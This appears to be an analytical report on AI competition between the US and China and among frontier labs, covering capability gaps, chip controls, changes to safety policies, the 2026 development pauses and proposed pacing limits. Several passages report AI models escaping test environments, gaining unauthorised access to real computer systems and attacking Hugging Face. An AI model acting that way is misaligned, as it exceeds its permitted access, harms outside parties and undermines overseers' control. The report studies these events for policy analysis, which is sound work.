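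Alibaba, which runs online shops and a large cloud business, develops the Qwen models. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, told investors in February 2025 that AGI was the main goal of its AI strategy. That September, at Alibaba's own cloud conference, he said AGI was certain to arrive and would be only a step towards superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues cite an NBC News report from the following month headlined "China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence". But Alibaba rents out computers, so it has good reason to predict huge demand for them.

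Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi chatbot, has described AGI as its aim since Yang Zhilin founded it in 2023. Z.ai and MiniMax both named AGI as a goal in the documents for their Hong Kong listings. The same documents show that Z.ai sold mainly to organisations in China, often installing its models on the customers' own computers. MiniMax earned most of its revenue from consumer apps such as Talkie, in which people chat with invented characters, and Hailuo.

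Investors are betting that Z.ai will become a much bigger business, though not necessarily that it will build AGI. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI models, put its market value at $65 billion in July 2026, up from $7 billion in January. That was about 600 times its 2025 revenue of $105 million. Z.ai's revenue had doubled every year since 2022, but even if that continued, it would reach only about $6.7 billion in 2031.

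The Chinese term *tongyong rengong zhineng* can mean either AGI or the looser "general-purpose AI", so a company could use it to describe a chatbot. Liang and Wu clearly meant something more ambitious. These companies say they have much the same goal as OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and they have the same commercial reasons for saying so.

### What the Chinese government wants

China's main policy on using AI is "AI Plus", which its cabinet, the State Council, issued in August 2025. The State Council wants AI to spread through science, industry, consumer products, public services and government, and calls for international cooperation. It aims for more than 70% take-up of smart devices and AI agents by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. These are targets for use, so China could meet them with models a year behind the frontier.

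The policy supports the view that China is pursuing diffusion, the spread of AI through the economy, rather than AGI. RAND expects the two countries to compete mainly on diffusion, where a country that starts slowly can still catch up.

There is some evidence against this view. The Politburo, the Communist Party's top policymaking body, called for attention to general AI in April 2023, and the city of Beijing published measures to promote it the next month, though both used the ambiguous Chinese term. Local government funds have also invested in Z.ai. The Australian Institute of International Affairs article portrays China as pursuing "AGI supremacy" and cites a 2025 report that found more than 250 state-backed AI data centres there. But those data centres could run factory software and hospital chatbots as easily as train a frontier model.

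The two aims also overlap, because businesses need good general models to do their part in AI Plus. The government therefore has reason to support DeepSeek and Z.ai even if it has no interest in AGI. If one of these companies came close to AGI, the government could change its priorities quickly. Its published plans are good evidence of what it wants now, but a secret project would not appear in them.

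### How far behind the Chinese models are

Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. The difference on its Capabilities Index was 8 points, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. A model typically holds the overall lead for seven weeks, less than half of that four-month lag.

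The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has looked only at skills used in hacking and cyber defence. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. But in October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on cyber tasks. The gap may have stopped narrowing, or the two organisations' tests may differ.

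| Comparison | What the tests cover | Estimated gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best open models and best closed models, since January 2026 | Many abilities combined | Four months on average | Epoch AI |
| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro against closed models | Cyber tasks | Four to seven months | AISI |
| GLM-5.3 against the best closed models | Cyber tasks | Six to seven months | Epoch AI |
| GLM-5.2 against GPT-5.2 | Overall capability | About six months, from the release dates | CAISI |

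None of these figures directly measures how far China is behind the United States. Epoch AI's four-month figure is the gap between open and closed models, and both countries release both kinds. Alibaba has kept some of its largest models closed, while American companies have released open ones. AISI's estimate covers two models and one set of skills, and a model that is good at finding flaws in software may be less good at law or biology.

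Public benchmarks may also favour the open models. *How far behind are open models* argues that they understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would turn four months into nearly eight. But private tests can overstate the gap, because testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, whose versions may perform worse than the originals. Outside tests also can't include the models that a developer keeps to itself.

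Copying makes the gap harder to interpret. Graphistry tested GLM-5.2 on cyber investigations, and its researchers suggest in Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) that Z.ai may have illegally distilled the model from GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, which means training it on their answers. The claim is unproven, and Z.ai did not respond to Axios. If it is true, the gap shows how quickly Z.ai can follow American developers, but not whether it could overtake them.

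### What chip controls do

Companies need a US licence to sell advanced AI chips to China. The most advanced chip China can buy this way is Nvidia's H200, a second-tier product, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A developer with fewer or slower chips has to make its training runs smaller or wait longer for them to finish.

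The shortage may hurt experiments even more. Developers spend most of their research compute on them, and a company without enough compute will probably cut experiments before it cuts the training run for its next product. Liang said in 2024 that DeepSeek's problem was the embargo on advanced chips rather than money. Money matters too, since Z.ai spends far less on research than Anthropic does.

Chinese companies could partly avoid the controls by renting chips in data centres abroad. On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department restricted this remote access too. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the state-run newspaper Global Times.

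That month, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because China was trying to build its own chips. He thought China was probably "many years behind". If China's leaders believed that AGI was close and that the first country to build it would dominate the rest, we would expect them to want as many H200s as they could get. Waiting for better Chinese chips makes more sense for a government that expects a long contest.

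This is useful evidence against a sprint to AGI, but it comes from one official, who wants the controls to look effective. Companies that could rent better chips abroad also had less need to buy H200s. The evidence will be stronger if the new restrictions stop those rentals and orders stay low.

### Are the two countries racing?

In 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum gave three reasons to think that no race to AGI was under way. Governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, skilled people still moved between countries and leading laboratories, and developers released many frontier models for anyone to download. They thought all three would be quite unlikely in a race.

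The argument about government money was always weaker for the United States, where the largest technology companies spend enough to make a state project unnecessary. Open release is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a developer several months behind gives the leaders little by publishing its model and may win customers from them. Even so, Rendall and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2026. They did not see the secrecy or technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and noted that the US government had repeatedly loosened its chip controls, including by allowing H200 sales.

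Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that a race would be a mistake for both countries. They start from a prisoner's dilemma in which each country gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one country races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0.

They then reduce two of these payoffs. If both countries race, each gets 1 instead of 2, because a race makes a catastrophe more likely. A country that races alone gets 3 instead of 4, because building AGI first may not bring lasting dominance. With these numbers, a country whose rival holds back gains nothing by racing.

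The numbers are only meant to rank the outcomes, and if racing alone were worth even slightly more than 3, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma again. Even with these numbers, a country whose rival is already racing does better by racing too, since it gets 1 rather than 0. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that no rival is certain to race, and that a country makes its rival more likely to race by starting first. Their argument therefore depends heavily on whether each government believes the other is racing.

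Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, argues in *The most dangerous fiction* that the story of China racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", a passage Rendall and colleagues quote. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite his finding that neither public statements nor visible investment supports the idea that China is racing to build AGI.

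American officials have talked this way. In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended racing to AGI through a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb. The government's 2025 AI Action Plan calls it "imperative that the United States and its allies win this race". Such language comes close to a stated belief that being first matters, though officials can also use it to promote a policy they would want anyway.

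The companies have used China to argue against restrictions. OpenAI warned that rules on training with copyrighted material would hurt America's prospects against China. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei have said that a more democratic world depends on democracies developing AGI before authoritarian states do. In August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg wrote in favour of actions that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

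Rendall and colleagues compare the industry's lobbying with past cases in which groups that had inside information and something to gain exaggerated a foreign threat. The companies have something to gain, but that doesn't make them wrong about China. With a gap of only several months, Chinese developers might overtake American ones that stopped for a year. But if the Chinese models depend on copying American ones, a pause in the United States would slow Chinese developers too.

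### The talks between Trump and Xi

In September 2026 China and the United States discussed AI during trade talks. China's commerce ministry called this their first AI dialogue under that arrangement, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Later that month Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up an AI safety channel, and the White House said they had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that a new "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November.

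Describing the plan on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and that they had agreed to alert each other directly to serious incidents. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also quotes him as saying the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". None of these measures would require companies in either country to develop AI more slowly.

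Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the new chip restrictions. Xi called for closer coordination on AI's safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control. Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. No written statement from the talks included this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The agreement concerns military use of AI, so it would not stop either country from trying to build AGI first.

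The day after the meeting, Trump announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails". In September, he had been reluctant to add any because he wanted to preserve America's lead. He did not explain what the guardrails would be or when the two governments would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). In RAND's model of two countries, restraint is stable only if each believes the other is holding back. Neither leader has announced a limit on development or a way to check what the other country is building. The two leaders expect to meet again in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

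At the same press conference, Trump said that the United States was first in the field, that China was second, and that "Whoever wins SI [super intelligence] wins". Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) also reports the view of Cui Fan, a trade professor in Beijing, that Washington wants the two countries to manage the risks together while the United States keeps its technological advantage. If China's leaders believe Trump about what the winner gets, they have less reason to accept second place.

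## Has competition made developers less careful?

Developers in a race would sacrifice something they value, most likely safety, to move faster. The best evidence on this is in their own safety policies, where OpenAI and Anthropic have both written that they could change their requirements in response to a rival's conduct. Reports of shortened testing and the warnings of a researcher who resigned are weaker evidence. Expert surveys are weaker still, because they collect opinions about what competition might do rather than records of what it did.

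### OpenAI's clause about competitors

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three dangerous abilities: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, hacking, and improving AI itself. If a model reaches the "High" threshold in any of them, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. If it reaches the "Critical" threshold, OpenAI must also have safeguards during development.

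The version of 15 April 2025 includes an exception. If another developer builds or releases such a system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements for that ability. It must first "rigorously confirm" what the rival has done, and then meet three conditions:

1. The change must not "meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm".
2. OpenAI must acknowledge the change publicly.
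3. Its safeguards must stay "more protective" than the rival's.

OpenAI's reason is that its own safeguards would do less good if a rival's release made the world much more dangerous. If anyone could download a model that helps make a biological weapon, ChatGPT's refusal to help would protect few people. This is reasonable, but it also means that the first condition gets easier to meet as the world becomes more dangerous, because a second unsafe model adds less risk than the first.

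The third condition offers limited protection, because OpenAI could weaken its safeguards a great deal and still be more protective than a rival that had almost none. But two companies with this clause couldn't keep weakening their safeguards in response to each other. If one relaxed its rules, it would have to remain more careful than the other, which would then have no grounds to relax its own.

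Rivals also affect OpenAI's ordinary release decisions. When its internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk" from dangerous models that other developers have already released. The framework does not apply the three conditions to this judgement, so a rival's release could make the group more willing to approve a model without OpenAI having to say so publicly.

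Fortune (2025) reported that the exception drew criticism when OpenAI published it. The exception shows that OpenAI is prepared to be less careful because of a rival, but not that it has been. In August 2026 the company said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Removing the exception or adding stricter conditions would give OpenAI less room to follow a careless rival.

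In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind also warned that its adoption of the framework's protections might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic dropped this promise in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

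Anthropic blames a "collective action problem" in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). It argues that if a careful developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. PC Gamer reported that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that committing alone made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

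However, Anthropic wrote that this situation "has not yet arisen". It gave up the promise because of what it expected rivals to do, not because one had just released something dangerous.

Anthropic (2026) also gave other reasons. Its thresholds had proved ambiguous. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. Slower laboratory trials were inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time they finished. Governments had also acted slowly, and one company might be unable to provide the strictest protections alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report that called security against the most capable states "currently not possible".

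Anthropic expected to have trouble meeting its own requirements because of these problems. A company without competitors could have responded to each one by waiting, at the cost of some revenue, so competition helps explain why Anthropic changed the requirements instead of preparing to stop.

The table shows what Anthropic promises instead, based on the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The first two promises apply to "highly capable" models, which could replace the company's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress.

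| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead | Delay as needed until it can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Every competitor with such a model has strong protections | Match or exceed them, and delay if necessary |
| A competitor has a better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

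Anthropic makes no promise to delay when rivals are close behind and at least one is careless, which is when a race would be most dangerous. The first commitment would also rarely apply, because leads have typically lasted about seven weeks, and Anthropic would seldom have the "clear evidence" it requires that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. In this, Anthropic resembles the leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, who is fully careful only when far ahead.

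The practical change may be smaller than it looks. Anthropic could always revise its policy, and it warned in earlier versions that it might weaken key commitments if other developers didn't keep similar ones. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi criticised the company for "basically giving up on hard commitments", but thought it better to break them officially than silently.

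This evidence comes closest to meeting the fourth test, because Anthropic gave up a safety commitment and named competition as a reason. But the commitment was a promise about the future, and dropping it does not show that any model Anthropic has released was less safe as a result.

### Reports of shortened testing

OpenAI updated its framework in April 2025, just after reports that it had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4, according to The Decoder. In the framework, OpenAI explains that advances in reasoning let it improve models with less training, so it can release them more often and needs tests that keep up. Every model the framework covers therefore goes through automated tests. Slower "deep dives", such as laboratory studies and attempts by experts to misuse the model, take place periodically or when the Safety Advisory Group wants more evidence.

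A shorter review can be just as thorough if software does in an hour what used to take staff a week. But automated tests find only what their designers thought to look for, and a laboratory study of biological risks can't be finished overnight, whatever software is used.

Technical progress, to which OpenAI attributes its faster releases, makes them possible but does not explain why the company would want to release models more often. Competition is a likely reason, as it reportedly was for the early release of GPT-5.2. That release sacrificed safety only if OpenAI also dropped or shortened tests to meet the earlier date, and The Verge's report does not establish that it did.

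Developers have also relaxed their testing rules without citing competition. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the abilities it must test for under the framework. It said persuasion didn't fit its definition of severe harm, which is thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It said it would deal with political manipulation through its other policies.

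In October 2024, after finishing one round of tests three days late, Anthropic began requiring a full round every six months instead of every three. It made the change to avoid "rushed elicitation", or hurried attempts to find out what a model can do. A substantial increase in a model's computing power would still trigger tests sooner. Less frequent tests could be safer if each one is better, so the looser schedule is weak evidence of carelessness.

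### What a departing researcher saw

Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He said that Anthropic and OpenAI were more focused on beating each other and their global competitors than on safety, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About Dangers of AI Development* (2026). Anthropic had recently said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension".

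But Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. He worried about what would happen as the pressure grew. "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners", he said. His resignation is therefore evidence that a well-placed researcher expected Anthropic to sacrifice safety.

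He also had limited time to witness one, having spent only four months at Anthropic. The headline of Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026) gives three years at the lab, but that total includes his time at OpenAI. He worked on pre-training, so he would have known a lot about how fast the models were improving, but he may have seen much less of the tests before release or the decisions that followed them.

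Coxon's motives seem less of a problem, since he gave up money to speak by leaving before any of his Anthropic shares vested. Two current employees publicly agreed with him, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). One of them, Evan Hubinger, also said that Anthropic had no plan yet, presumably meaning a plan for keeping superintelligent AI safe. That is alarming coming from the head of alignment science, but a company can lack such a plan without having skipped any of its existing tests.

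### What 272 experts expected

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts on 24 AI risks. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's ratings and reasons, and can then change their answers. The study had three rounds in late 2025.

Experts estimated how likely each risk in their field was to cause different levels of harm over the next five years. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. On average, the experts gave "competitive dynamics" a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe if companies and governments carried on as before, and a 7% chance with practical and cost-effective precautions. Its average severity, 3.49 out of 5, tied for the highest in the study.

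We can't use these answers to judge whether competition makes developers careless, because the experts started from a definition of competitive dynamics in which rapid development in an AI "race" increases the risk of unsafe releases. They estimated how much harm this would cause. The definition also included competition between "state-like actors", so the 16.6% isn't an estimate for companies alone.

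The result is also harder to interpret because either a $100 billion loss or a million deaths counts as a catastrophe, though the deaths would be far worse. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that some experts may have focused on one kind of harm. When all the experts chose the three risks that worried them most, competitive dynamics was not among the five they chose most often.

The experts' reasons are more useful here than their percentages. Some of them named race pressure and the advantage of moving first as contributing to the most severe risks. Saeri and colleagues explain this through incentives, since a developer that slows down for safety bears the burden itself while most of the benefit goes to others.

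### Other reasons for carelessness

A developer with no competitors could still be careless through inexperience, optimism or a wish to save money. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. In a letter to Congress, Anthropic said its incidents were best understood as a "consequence of the misconfiguration" of the tests, but it later retreated from the letter, according to Nathan Calvin, an AI-safety advocate quoted by thezvi.

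Either inexperience with systems this capable or haste could explain the incidents, since both can lead people to configure tests badly.

Optimism about safety is a less convincing explanation for developers' speed, at least among senior staff. The Indian Express' *Gambling with our lives* reports Coxon as saying that many executives and senior researchers choose moderate words in public but "express fear privately". If he is right, these people are moving quickly despite their fears about the technology.

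Safety measures can have drawbacks for a company even without a race, but competition can add to those drawbacks. Dario Amodei says that Anthropic's filters against biological weapons also block many legitimate questions, and that rivals win business by advertising more permissive models. Anthropic kept the filters, so it gave up sales for safety. Its rivals may have loosened their own filters to attract customers, or they may have judged such strict ones unnecessary.

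Safety can also be a selling point. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks broadly similar to Anthropic's within months of its first policy, and GovAI counts 11 companies that have followed Anthropic's example. But a written framework is a much smaller sacrifice than a delayed model, and companies can leave themselves exceptions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) is better evidence that competition doesn't always reduce caution. In it, the company says it introduced new safety requirements that "slow the pace of model releases". It tightened its rules after the summer's security incident, while its rivals were still close.

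### Must a careful developer stay at the front?

Amodei argues that Anthropic can make the industry safer by showing that a company can build advanced AI responsibly. He calls this a "race to the top" and says it is "hugely more effective" if the company setting the example is at the frontier. On this view, a careful developer that fell behind would lose its influence over the others.

This argument is dangerous because it can justify almost any speed. A developer that must stay at the front has to keep up with the others, however fast they go. Every developer that considers itself the most careful can reason the same way, so each could speed up believing it was making the industry safer. Coxon accused Anthropic of this kind of thinking, saying the company believed that if it did not develop advanced AI first, somebody else would do so without adequate safety measures.

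Calvin pointed to Anthropic's computing deals, its heavy spending on automating AI research and its weaker commitment to pause, and quoted its remark that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei replied that the computing deals and the research were ordinary business, and that Anthropic needed more flexible safety rules. He listed costly steps the company had taken for safety, including supporting California's AI law, refusing to sell to companies under Chinese control, and delaying the wide release of its Mythos models.

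These steps are good evidence that Anthropic will make sacrifices for safety, but the argument also depends on how its presence changes other developers. Suppose four developers each have a 5% chance of causing a disaster, independently of one another. The chance that at least one does so is about 19%. Now a more careful company joins them, with a 1% chance. If the others follow its example and cut their risk to 4% each, the total risk falls to about 16%. If competition from the newcomer raises their risk to 6% each, the total rises to about 23%.

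There is some evidence that Anthropic has both made its rivals more careful and made them hurry. Other companies copied its safety policy, which also helped to inform early laws. Anthropic published that policy in September 2023, when OpenAI's GPT-4 was widely regarded as the best model, so it did not need to be in the lead to have influence. But pressure from Anthropic's coding models may have hurried OpenAI's release of GPT-5. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

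### Evidence that would separate the explanations

The most useful evidence would be dated records of which tests a developer planned and which it completed, especially records from the weeks around a rival's launch.

| Explanation for carelessness | What the records would show |
|---|---|
| Competition | The developer cuts tests when a rival is close or announces a launch, and restores them when its lead grows |
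| Inexperience | Mistakes become rarer as staff learn, whatever rivals do |
| Cost | The developer cuts the most expensive tests first, even when no rival is close |
| Optimism | Tests are thin even when the developer has plenty of time, and staff privately rate the danger as low |

The early release of GPT-5.2 would be a good first case to examine. If OpenAI kept its original test plan, competition changed the release date without reducing the testing. If managers removed tests and cited Google as the reason, that would be direct evidence that competition made OpenAI less careful.

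Outsiders might eventually learn some of this from reviews that companies commission. Anthropic says it will hire a third party about once a year to check whether it followed the main procedures in its policy. That review would be more informative if it also recorded when the company changed a test plan and what reason managers gave at the time.

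## Can a developer slow down while its rivals continue?

If AI developers cared only about coming first, none would slow down unless the others did too. Between August and November 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each stopped or postponed some of their work without an agreement that the others would do the same, after AI agents from several companies had broken into outsiders' computers. These decisions are a rough test of whether the companies are racing. A "pause" can mean anything from cancelling a product to starting a training run a few weeks late, so the details of each decision matter.

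### What stopped and what continued

Almost everything outsiders know about these pauses comes from the companies themselves. OpenAI described its August pause in *Path to Astra*, a September post. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman described the next one in *People must remain in control of the future*, an OpenAI statement of 30 November. Anthropic announced its first pause on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. ETV Bharat reported Mark Zuckerberg's remark that Meta had delayed its Muse model. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* gives the date OpenAI halted GPT-6.1 Astra, and WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* covers Anthropic's later delay.

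| Developer and date (2026) | What stopped | What continued | Reason given | Known cost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release, for two weeks; its largest planned training run, until 28 August | Other training | Safety, after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models | Not disclosed | OpenAI |
| Anthropic, August | Riskier training environments, for several weeks; outside hacking tests | Other training | Better alignment and security | Not disclosed | Anthropic |
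| Meta, by mid-September | Launch of its Muse model | Unknown | Safety and security | Not disclosed | ETV Bharat |
| OpenAI, September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Work on less capable models | Safety and security work | "Real competitive cost", no figure | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, 28 September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Sales of GPT-6 Astra | Unauthorised behaviour by the model | A lost launch, no figure | KTVU |
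| Anthropic, 30 November | Pre-training of its next frontier model, for at least six weeks | Smaller research; sales of existing models | Better security and alignment | Six weeks or more on that model | WPXI |

Most of these pauses came after something went wrong at the company. Even a company racing to build AGI would have reason to pause then, since a developer whose agents attack strangers has to worry about lawsuits and new laws as well as safety.

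Anthropic's November delay is a better test, because Dario Amodei says that no incident caused it. He moved the start of pre-training from November to January and will extend the delay if he isn't satisfied by then. The delay is partly meant to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. A company determined to win would also want that protection, since stolen weights could help its rivals catch up. Delaying to work on alignment, which means making a model act as people intend, looks more like a sacrifice, though customers want that too.

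Staff moves are stronger evidence than the dates. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers who had worked on making Anthropic's models more capable have joined safety, monitoring and safeguards teams, and that more than 100 other employees are following them. Such people are scarce, and rivals were bidding for them a year earlier.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI came close to stopping all research. Amodei acknowledges that smaller experiments continue and will make up for some of the delay. When OpenAI restricted its Astra models in August, most of the freed chips went to other models within a week. By 22 November the company had published test scores for GPT-6.2 and a newer internal model, though it may have trained both before the September pause.

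Anthropic was also starting from a much faster pace than a year earlier. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast. At double speed, a company that stopped all research for six weeks out of every 26 would still make as much progress in the other 20 weeks as it had made in 40 weeks the year before.

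### Amodei's case for pacing

*Pacing* means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Employees of AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, which Amodei links to when he states his own goal. Employees can press their company to slow down even if its rivals don't, because a company that ignores them may lose people it can't easily replace.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had begun to help build its successors, and progress had been "drastically faster" since about the summer. The second was his fear that a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could do far more damage if it were more capable. He worried that within six to 12 months such a swarm might take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers,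 but he gave no calculation to support this.

He thinks the same proposal made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have used the extra time well. The models of that period couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so researchers could have learned little from them about the dangers of later systems. Current models can do both, and he believes that an extra year or two of work on them, before AI reaches critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk.

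Amodei's plan had three steps. First, each frontier developer would give outside evaluators roughly the access that an employee has. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Finally, their governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. The evaluators matter most for the other two steps, because each side must be able to check what the other is doing.

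*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned the plan into an outline for American law. Developers would have to assess a model's risks before training it or using it internally, submit to outside tests, and admit evaluators. A government agency could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk. The law would also slow frontier development directly. Amodei prefers to do this by stopping models that pass a capability threshold without matching safeguards, rather than by capping the computing power that companies devote to making models more capable.

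His most original proposal is that a company wait 60 to 90 days after training a significantly more capable model before using it to improve future models. In the meantime, researchers would have to build the next model with help from the older model, so each round of self-improvement would take longer. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period as an experiment, with an exemption for safety work.

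### OpenAI's proposed limits

Altman and Brockman published their statement a few hours after Amodei's second essay. They want "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", which developers could raise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. A developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit. To pass the first, it would have to show that people can still monitor what its models are doing.

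Their argument applies even to well-designed AI, because a perfectly aligned system might still be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding. They also write that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender control to it.

In the statement, Altman and Brockman reject a race with a single winner and say that many companies should be able to succeed. But they also complain of having to make safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. Their predicament resembles RAND's coordination game, in which each side would hold back if it could trust the other to do so.

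Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that the statement doesn't specify where the first limit would be, name anyone to check compliance, or set a penalty for a breach. Amodei would leave these matters to Congress and a public agency, whereas OpenAI's proposal relies on agreement among the companies.

### Perplexity as a speedometer

Any agreed limit needs a measure. On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. For a test with N tokens, where p₁ is the probability that the model gave to the token that really came first, p₂ to the one that came second, and so on:

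log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N

Perplexity is e raised to that power. HeadTopics' *OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開* (2026) gives the example of a model that always narrows the next token down to ten equally likely candidates, which has a perplexity of 10. A perfect predictor would score 1, which is impossible in practice because most sentences can continue in several natural ways.

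The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports OpenAI's scores on held-out data from its own codebase. The third column below converts each score into the geometric average of the probabilities that the model gave to the correct tokens.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Probability of the correct token | What OpenAI associates with this level |
|---|---|---|---|
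| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Later OpenAI model | About 0.76 | 47% | Answers to open problems in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Unknown, but probably transformative |

Small improvements in prediction have therefore accompanied large changes in what models can do. Pachocki admits that nobody could have foreseen which abilities would appear at which score. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) points out that the range in the last row is his extrapolation, not a proposed limit. He suggests that developers pause at some agreed level until they reach a milestone, such as a better way to monitor a model's reasoning.

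Comparing companies is difficult because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two companies' models predict a passage equally well, so that the logarithms in the formula add up to −200 for each. If one company's software splits the passage into 250 tokens and the other's splits it into 200, their models score 0.80 and 1.00 respectively. That gap is more than twice the one between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, even though neither model is better. Dividing by the number of characters instead would fix this, but a model would still score better on text that resembled its training data.

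OpenAI's test uses the company's private code, which probably favours its own models. But Microsoft reported a score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model on the same dataset, similar to that of the model underlying GPT-5.6 Sol. Rivals can therefore compare models if they share a test, though they would have to trust one another not to train on it.

A more serious weakness is that perplexity covers only pre-training. thezvi observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's chart shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Most of OpenAI's progress in those years came from post-training, and a limit based on perplexity alone would have allowed nearly all of it. Pachocki lists this weakness himself and wants to combine perplexity with other measurements.

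### How rivals responded

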